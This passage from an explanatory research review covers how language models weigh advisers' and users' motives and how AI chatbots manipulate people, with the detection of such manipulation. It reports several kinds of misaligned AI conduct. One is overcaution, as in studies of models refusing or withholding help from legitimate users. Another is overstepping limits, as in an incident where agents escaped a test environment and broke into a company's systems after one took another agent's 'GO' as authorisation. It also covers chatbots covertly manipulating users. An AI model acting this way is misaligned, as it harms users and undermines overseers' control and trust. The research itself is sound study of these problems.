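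A high correlation doesn't show that a model trusts people the right amount. A model that rated every option 20 points too high would have the same correlation as one that got every rating right. The models also judged all 16 advisers in a single conversation, and each new case was presented as a variation on the first, so it was fairly obvious that the adviser and the bonus were what mattered.

### Sponsored videos

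Real advertisements don't state the size of the bonus. Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B. Each language model rated the product's quality, how good the deal was for the channel, and how much viewers could trust the channel to care about them. The correlation between the quality ratings and the rational model's predictions was now below 0.2 in all twelve combinations of language model and prompt, and slightly negative in two.

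Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, raised the correlation in all twelve combinations. The increase was statistically significant in eight, but the highest correlation was only 0.31. In one of the GPT-4o set-ups with the added sentence, the correlation fell from 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts to about zero for the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

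The sample may also explain part of the drop. Every speaker was a paid sponsor, so trust and incentives probably varied much less than in the scenarios. A factor that hardly varies can't explain much of the difference between ratings. The transcripts also describe the products, and a sensible listener would take that into account to some extent. Wu and colleagues accept that the models may have been responding to signs of competence, which the rational model leaves out. They compared the ratings only with the rational model's predictions, so people's ratings of the same advertisements might not have matched those predictions any better.

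### Agents that follow harmful advice

An agent that acts on bad advice can do more damage than a model that gives a product the wrong rating. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

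Robinson and colleagues tested six models from 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked through 24 tasks under three conditions, which were alone, with a benevolent adviser, and with a malicious adviser. GPT-5 played the adviser and always knew the right answer. The tested models knew only that an outside adviser was making suggestions.

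| Task | Number of tasks | Solved alone | With malicious adviser | With benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a safe game download among websites with real scams and viruses | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Pick the best of four online listings, one of them a scam | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Pick the one code change of four that safely fixes a flaw | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

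Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping task, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random. Skill at a task didn't reliably protect a model from bad advice about it. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in web navigation but only 10 in choosing code, although there were just four web tasks, so the larger drop represents three tasks.

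Some trust in an unknown adviser is reasonable, since most advice is probably well meant. With these gains and losses, an agent that listens as readily as these did benefits overall if more than about 67 per cent of its advisers are benevolent. But the models could have done much better than by trusting everybody. In a variant of the experiment, they rated the advised action on a scale from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible), and their ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for benevolent advice.

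Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted the adviser naively. The ratings show that the models had this ability, but not that they had already judged the advice harmful when they followed it in the main experiment, because the request for a rating may have prompted a check they otherwise skipped. Claude Opus 4.8 also rated malicious advice at only −0.17 on average, so it may have misjudged a fair number of individual cases.

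### A running estimate of the adviser's usefulness

Robinson and colleagues' remedy is a "vigilance harness", software that queries the model three times in separate contexts so that the adviser's persuasive wording can't influence the judgement of the action:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another query sees the action but not the advice, and rates its value $v$ from −1 to 1.
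3. A third query sees neither, and picks the action that the model would take on its own.

The harness then updates $\lambda$, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats $(1+v)/2$ as the chance that a benevolent adviser would give such advice and $(1-v)/2$ as the chance that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule gives a new probability $P$ that the adviser is benevolent, and $\lambda$ moves part of the way towards it:

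$$P=\frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda+(1-v)(1-\lambda)},\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\alpha\,|v|\,(P-\lambda).$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the harness uses it only when $\lambda$ is higher than $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7 and the first piece of advice gets a rating of −0.5. Then $P$ is 0.25, $\lambda$ falls to 0.44, and the harness ignores the advice. If the rating is 0.8 instead, $\lambda$ rises to 0.66, but the harness still ignores the advice despite the high rating. The first piece of advice needs a rating of about 0.9 before the harness follows it.

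| Set-up | Solved with malicious adviser | Solved with benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the prompt that the advice may be manipulative | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness undid most of the damage from malicious advice, and more of it than the warning did, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. Agents without an adviser solved 71.2 per cent of the tasks, so at this setting the harness had nearly the same effect as ignoring the adviser. If half of all advisers were malicious, agents with the harness would do no better than agents without an adviser.

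A lower threshold worked better in two of the three environments. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the harness follows a first suggestion whenever its rating is positive. Agents then solved 57 per cent of the shopping and code tasks with a malicious adviser and 97 per cent with a benevolent one, compared with 67 per cent alone. This setting is therefore better than ignoring the adviser if more than about a quarter of advisers are benevolent. But in web navigation, where the models had rated even the right links at about zero, agents solved only 33 per cent of tasks with a benevolent adviser. With only 24 tasks in all, small differences mean little, but the gain of 36 points under malicious advice is too large to be luck.

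The harness depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at spotting harmful moves, and the plain warning protected them better than the harness did. An adviser could also build up trust and then exploit it, as enemies do in Sobel's theory of credibility. After three suggestions rated 0.8, $\lambda$ reaches 0.85. A fourth rated −0.5 lowers it only to 0.80, still above 0.7, so the harness would follow advice that the model had just rated as harmful. Robinson and colleagues' malicious adviser gave bad advice throughout, so their experiment didn't test this.

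### Recognising a motive and acting on it

Researchers who study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, had already noticed that models may correctly predict what another player will do and then fail to use the prediction. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) calls the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares having the first without the second to predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. It also describes a game in which two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than apart. GPT-4 could explain that the players should take turns, but didn't do so when it played.

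The gap persists in newer tests. On the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), which require agents to coordinate in a simulated environment, Gemini-Pro answered 63 per cent of the questions about other agents' beliefs correctly but completed only 7 per cent of the tasks. Completing a task also takes other skills, so some of these failures may have been unrelated to reasoning about other agents. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is a closer parallel to the malicious adviser. It found that models could detect fabricated statistics in isolation but trusted them in conversation.

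Functional ability doesn't guarantee literal ability either. Riemer and colleagues trained a reasoning model that adapted to its partners better than it predicted them. A listener can learn to respond well to a certain kind of speaker without being able to say what that speaker wants. For example, a regular customer may learn to ignore one seller's first offer without knowing what the seller is trying to achieve with it.

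In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) separated the two abilities in a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, each player chooses one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were computer programs that formed beliefs about the other player, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent expected and how likely it was to choose each place.

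When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief to use instead of its own estimate, the share of decisions in which it chose the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent, over 54 decisions. It was much worse at working out that belief itself from the record of earlier rounds. In a separate test, its estimates had about twice the squared error of a constant guess of 50 per cent. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents, and its mean squared error rose more than fourfold when they stopped telling it what type of opponent it faced.

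Good results in such a game are weak evidence that a model understands its opponent. The seeker should look on the left whether the opponent has a 55 or a 95 per cent chance of hiding there, so a poor forecast often leads to the right move. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own clearly improved its results as hider but not as seeker. The same request made Qwen2.5-32B play much worse against one simple opponent. Wu and colleagues also found, with advice, that more reasoning about the other side doesn't always help.

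Models fail in the advice experiments and in hide-and-seek for different reasons. An agent choosing between code changes can judge the advised change by reading the code, whatever the adviser wants, and the models went wrong because they didn't rely on that judgement. In hide-and-seek, the model has nothing comparable to read and must infer what the opponent thinks from what the opponent has done. The customer who can't test a laptop before buying it is closer to the hide-and-seek case, because a reminder to be careful doesn't provide the information the customer lacks.

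### Users who conceal a harmful purpose

A model also has to judge its own users' motives. Most users ask for what they need and have no reason to hide why, but a few want help with something harmful and spread the request over several turns, none of which looks alarming on its own. *TRACE* (2026), a method for evaluating such conversations, has a level on its scale for cases where the overall direction is apparent but a helpful answer to the current turn would still be harmless.

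Bayes' rule describes how evidence of a harmful purpose builds up over a conversation. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and each of five turns is three times as likely to come from such a user as from an innocent one. If the turns are independent, the probability of a harmful purpose rises from 0.1 per cent to about 20 per cent. But the turns of a conversation are rarely independent, because one innocent reason can explain all of them. If one in 100 innocent users has a job that leads to exactly these questions, the probability can't rise above about 9 per cent, however many such questions the user asks.

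Even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people when harmful users are rare. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flags fewer than 1.5 per cent of harmless prompts on average. If it also caught 90 per cent of harmful users, and one user in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flagged user in 18 would have a harmful purpose. The average includes mathematics and coding problems, which few people would mistake for harmful requests. On a set of general instructions, the detector wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent, depending on the model it was built on.

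A model can ask users what they want the information for, but someone with a harmful purpose can claim to be taking a course as easily as someone who is taking one. The model may not need to know who is telling the truth if it can give help that serves the stated purpose and is of little use for the harmful one. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests in which the task stayed the same while the wording suggested a harmless, ambiguous or malicious purpose. When the purpose was ambiguous, replies that discussed the risky topic only in general terms were often still unsafe. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were unsafe much less often.

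### The cost of suspecting innocent users

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured what innocent users lose when a model misjudges them. They took 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, and listed the harmless information each user needed. The 14 models they tested supplied 10.5 to 37.6 per cent of it in their first reply. When the request included its purpose from the start, they supplied 25.1 to 72.1 per cent, so they had been withholding information they could have given.

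When users explained themselves in later turns, the models eventually supplied between 37.0 and 75.2 per cent. Users who only objected or rephrased the request got much less. Conversations reached similar levels of harmfulness however cautious the first reply had been, so an early refusal hindered innocent users without making the whole conversation safer. But all the simulated users were innocent, so the experiment shows how far an explanation changes a model's behaviour, not how well the model would distinguish a true explanation from the same words used by a deceiver.

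Models often seem to react to vocabulary instead of purpose. According to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2 per cent of 2,390 requests from people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" and 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests that didn't, and a difference remained even when users said they had permission. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had used language models for mental health support, users whom a model had wrongly treated as a risk said they felt insulted and watched, and wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing.

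Developers disagree about whether to infer a user's purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers to distinguish a user's literal request from the goal behind it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) judges a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users would make it. This approach avoids guessing at motives, but it treats everyone who sends the same request alike, so it has to refuse some legitimate users or help some attackers.

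General instructions to be more suspicious also risk making models distrust some speakers more than others. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic how much they trusted a stranger's report about the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. Only the description of the stranger changed. The models often declined to judge the stranger and set the reliability at exactly 50 per cent, which gives the report no weight. In the most extreme case, a model did this 46 per cent of the time when the stranger was Black and 9 per cent when the stranger was white.

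Looking only at the cases in which the models gave a judgement would miss this, because in those cases they trusted Black strangers slightly more. If a model rated everyone it assessed as 70 per cent reliable, those rates of declining would make its average trust 61 per cent for Black strangers and 68 per cent for white ones. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they declined, but feedback helped. After each of twelve rounds, the models learned whether the report had been true and received a score for how well they had placed their trust. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white strangers with the same record had fallen below 2 percentage points in four of the five set-ups. A model that suspects a user of a hidden purpose seldom gets such feedback, because it rarely finds out what the user did with the answer.

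## Detecting manipulation by AI systems in conversation with people

A chatbot that gives shopping advice may be as biased as a seller. The company that runs it may earn a commission on one product and may have instructed the chatbot to recommend it. The chatbot gains nothing from the sale, so it isn't obvious whether it has a hidden intention or only the company does.

### What a chatbot's intention could be

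On one view, an intention is a mental state, or an internal state that functions like one. To have an intention, a chatbot advising a customer would have to represent the outcome it is working towards and choose its words for their expected effect on the customer. Researchers can test this by looking for such representations inside the model and checking whether its advice changes when they alter them. They can also set tasks that a speaker can complete only by working out what the listener believes.

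Another view treats an intention as the goal that best predicts what the system says, whatever happens inside it. Investigators can test for that goal by changing the circumstances. Suppose the chatbot praises A's battery, switches to A's price when the customer says battery life doesn't matter, and starts recommending B on the day the commission moves to B. The goal of earning commissions then predicts its advice much better than the goal of helping the customer. Other goals may still fit the same behaviour if the chatbot also has false beliefs.

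An intention could also belong to the developer or operator, in which case the evidence would be in the chatbot's instructions, the rewards used to train it and the company's contracts with suppliers. This approach can miss influence that nobody planned. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr point out in *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) that training a model on people's approval can teach it to mirror users' opinions excessively. They define hidden intentions as covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's outputs, whether or not anyone planned them. This is closest to the view that an intention is the goal that best predicts the outputs.

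### Persuasion without a model of the listener

A successful persuader may not have understood the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the game, the persuader knows the effects of three policy proposals and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only some of the effects and starts out preferring C, but would prefer B if it knew everything. To succeed, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back others.

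Which facts a persuader should reveal depends on what the target already knows and values. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see this information, and in the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask for it or infer it. In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned to them. In the third, people acted on their own values.

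| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, hidden | Human persuaders, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out for itself what the target knew and valued, it did no better against the program than a persuader who revealed facts at random, who would succeed less than 10 per cent of the time. In the same condition of the second experiment, o3 persuaded about half of the people, although it asked them fewer than one question every two games about what they knew or wanted. Its messages in those games would have persuaded the program only 2 per cent of the time.

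Some of this success was probably harmless. People volunteered information that the program would not have revealed. The program also always kept its first choice when it rated two proposals equally, while people may have been willing to oblige the persuader. Judged by their assigned values, people almost never chose worse than the program would have. The 94 per cent in the third experiment comes from only 18 games.

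Moore and colleagues accept that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as difficulty with planning several steps ahead or with a partner that volunteered so little. The instructions also told o3 which proposal to promote, so its aim was never in doubt. But the results show that a system can influence people without clear signs that it has worked out what they think. A customer who realises that a chatbot has changed their mind therefore can't conclude that it planned to.

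Newer models can plan actions to shape what others believe, at least in simple settings. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models and 40 people could produce particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving the characters and objects around. For example, a player can make a character wrongly believe that a suitcase is in the lobby by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving it. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the humans.

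All the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones, and so did people, probably because producing a false belief requires the player to control what a character doesn't see. Slater and colleagues consider the models' result a good sign for safety, but it is weak evidence about whether a model is reluctant to deceive. The models were also assigned their goals, and the characters went wherever they were told.

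In 74 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but wrongly answered at least one question about a story with the same structure. Like the models that adapted to their partners better than they predicted them, a model can act successfully on beliefs but fail to describe them correctly.

### Whether people notice

The largest of the recent experiments comes from the AI developer Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a covert goal, or read cards that argued for one side. Some versions of the model were instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others were given only the covert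 goal and an instruction not to deceive.

In the policy discussions, 30.3 per cent of replies contained manipulative cues when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. An operator can therefore get some manipulation without asking for it. Yet the instructed and uninstructed versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour to a similar extent. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations don't establish causation, since a model might appeal to fear or guilt when somebody is already resisting. The model's influence was strongest in finance and weakest in health, so a test in one area is weak evidence about another.

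Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour, while other experiments suggest that most people don't recognise a chatbot's hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), at least three quarters of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In financial scenarios, 13 per cent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had a hidden aim, and 29 per cent did when it also had a set of psychological strategies. In emotional scenarios, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so other participants may have noticed one without mentioning it.

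The effects of manipulation may also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so, in both stricter and more lenient directions, and that the shifts were larger two weeks later. The 53 participants didn't realise it was trying to persuade them, and found it no more or less likeable than a chatbot without such instructions. The sample is small, but each participant talked to both chatbots, which makes the comparison more precise.

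*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closest to the customer's situation. Participants chose a book using a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers randomly selected which books were sponsored. One version of the chatbot had instructions to persuade people and conceal that it was doing so. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the results from 2,012 people, active persuasion led many more participants to choose sponsored books than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, a rough measure of how much they valued it, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it.

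Noticing manipulation and resisting it are partly separate. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured certain brands or added things they hadn't asked for. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. Participants who got no warnings followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Those warned by a separate program when a manipulative reply appeared followed 53.7 per cent, though they didn't flag significantly more replies. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

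A larger experiment found a stronger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone with questions about money towards risky decisions. About half saw labels on manipulative replies and could click to see the tactic, the suspicious words and the incentive behind the reply. On a 100-point scale, people without labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with labels moved 3.3 points.

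Even with the labels on screen, participants questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28.4 per cent and showed no resistance in 40.5 per cent. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels made people more discerning or only more distrustful. They might also have rejected honest advice that carried the same labels.

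### Detecting tactics from the text

Smith and colleagues had an unusually good source of labels for their experiment, because their software made the chatbot choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. The software then showed that choice to the participant, which ordinary users can't see. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but when two of them independently labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 out of 1). A language model agreed with them hardly more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11).

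A detector that recognises manipulative tactics may not show how much they influence people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. In most of them, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. They applied the prompts from four existing detection methods and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. Nearly all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The only significant one was 0.14, for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. Language models that predicted the person's new belief directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues point out that the earlier methods still do what their designers intended, since a manipulative tactic can fail to change anyone's mind.

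Srivastav and colleagues looked at detection more broadly. They describe ten kinds of hidden intention:

| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges so that nobody can hold it to a claim |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise or invents credentials and citations |
| Safetyism | Refuses or moralises about legitimate questions |
| Simulated consensus | Pretends that most people agree |
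| Unsafe coding | Offers convenient but insecure code |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes products without disclosing it |
| Political manipulation | Favours an ideology while appearing neutral |
| Selective personalisation | Flatters users and reinforces what they believe |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, guilt or false intimacy |
| Disinformation and bias | Presents false or slanted claims confidently |

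They found examples of all ten in publicly available models, though some don't clearly involve a hidden intention. When a user who felt fat admitted to ordering a family-size pizza, Grok 3 mocked the user for "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". This may be manipulative, but the user almost certainly noticed it. Insecure code may also involve no hidden intention, because the model may be unable to write secure code.

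To test detectors, the researchers needed to know which replies showed one of the ten behaviours. They wrote instructions that made two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, show a behaviour when a prompt touched on a chosen topic and answer normally otherwise. Each category had 400 prompts, half of them about the chosen topic. The labels recorded whether the instructions had triggered the behaviour, and human annotators checked a tenth of them. This should have been an easy test, since the behaviour was obvious and each conversation lasted one turn.

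Classifiers trained on examples mostly learned to recognise the topic rather than the behaviour. When the same behaviour appeared with a different topic, their F1 scores fell below 0.15 out of 1 for several categories. They also flagged harmless replies that used similar vocabulary.

Language models acting as judges did better, especially when their instructions described the exact behaviour to look for. GPT-4.1 then missed 12 per cent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others. But an auditor usually doesn't know which tactic to expect. When the instructions asked only about manipulation in general, results varied widely:

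| Judge | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Manipulative replies missed | Correct flags if 1% of replies were manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 1% |

Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once reduced its misses to 9 per cent but raised its false alarms to 29 per cent. Reasoning didn't reliably help either. The written reasoning of one open model, QwQ-32B, often contained arguments that a manipulative reply was harmless. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a kind of manipulation other than the one on its label, but this can't explain the misses.

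### When manipulation is rare

The values in the last column of the table are low for the same reason that detectors of rare harmful users flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

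A detector that caught every manipulative conversation would raise the share of correct flags to only 17 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent before half of the flags were correct.

Sending every flagged conversation to a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 77 per cent, but it would also raise the number of manipulative conversations missed from 10 in 100 to 19. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, whereas two language models reading the same words will probably often make the same mistakes.

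It is easier for an auditor to detect that a chatbot manipulates some users than to identify the conversations in which it does so. With this detector, an honest chatbot would produce about 500 flags in 10,000 conversations, and the number would usually fall between 456 and 544. A chatbot that manipulated 1 per cent of its users would produce about 585. But the auditor needs to know the detector's false-alarm rate precisely, because an honest chatbot would also produce about 585 flags if the true rate were 5.85 per cent rather than 5. One way to measure this rate is to run the same chatbot on the same questions without the suspected incentive, which usually requires the operator's cooperation.

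### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

Another approach is to measure whether a conversation leaves the listener further from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call this belief misalignment:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the relevant facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The listener's beliefs about them are $b_0$ before the conversation and $b_n$ after $n$ messages from the speaker. The double bars add up the differences between beliefs and facts, so a positive score means the listener's beliefs have moved further from the truth.

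Suppose a house has a garden but no garage and no new roof, and a buyer starts out 50 per cent sure of each of the three features. The buyer's beliefs are then 1.5 away from the truth in total. The seller says, "You'll never have trouble parking here." This is true because the street is always empty, so a detector that looked only for false statements would not flag it. But the buyer becomes 90 per cent sure that there is a garage, and the total distance rises by 0.4 to 1.9, for a score of 0.4.

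Adding up the facts has a drawback, though. If the seller mentions the garden in the same message and the buyer becomes certain of it, the distance falls to 1.4 and the score to −0.1. The buyer is better informed overall but still wrong about the garage, which may matter most.

Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 conversations between language models were. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the share of messages that a language model judged deceptive and 0.61 for the share that it judged false. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, in either direction, correlated almost as strongly as belief misalignment, at 0.74.

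The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play a seller arranging house viewings, and penalised it for belief misalignment over the whole conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. Its success at the seller's task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model on filtered example conversations reduced belief misalignment less, to 0.25, but left task success almost unchanged at 0.52.

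The buyer in these conversations was a language model, and a language model also estimated what the buyer believed. The trained seller may therefore have learned to keep that estimate accurate without necessarily learning to keep a person well informed. Belief misalignment also doesn't measure intention, because an honestly mistaken seller can score as badly as a liar.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

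Under some laws, a measure of effects may be useful even if it doesn't reveal an intention. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

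Since an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't always have to prove what a chatbot or its operator was trying to achieve. According to the law's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is still open to dispute. A company might say that its chatbot learned to manipulate people in training without anyone choosing that, and it isn't clear whose purpose would count in that case.

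A regulator could use a randomised experiment to show that a chatbot's instructions affect what customers buy. Suppose 40 per cent of customers buy product A when the chatbot has the suspicious instructions and 30 per cent do when it doesn't. At least a quarter of the customers who bought A under those instructions did so because of them, although nobody can tell which ones. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used a banned technique, since honest advice can change purchases too.

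Significant harm is harder to demonstrate this way because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured smaller changes, such as whether people gave up part of a bonus to try a fictitious supplement. They suggest that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, but a customer who buys a slightly worse laptop has probably not suffered significant harm in the legal sense.

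Srivastav and colleagues conclude that current detectors are too unreliable to enforce the ban. Their conclusion is most convincing when a regulator is searching ordinary conversations for unknown tactics. A regulator with a specific complaint can ask a judge model about one tactic, read the operator's instructions, and test the chatbot with and without them. If the influence comes from training and nobody intended it, the instructions may show no sign of it, and the regulator would have to compare the chatbot with one trained differently.
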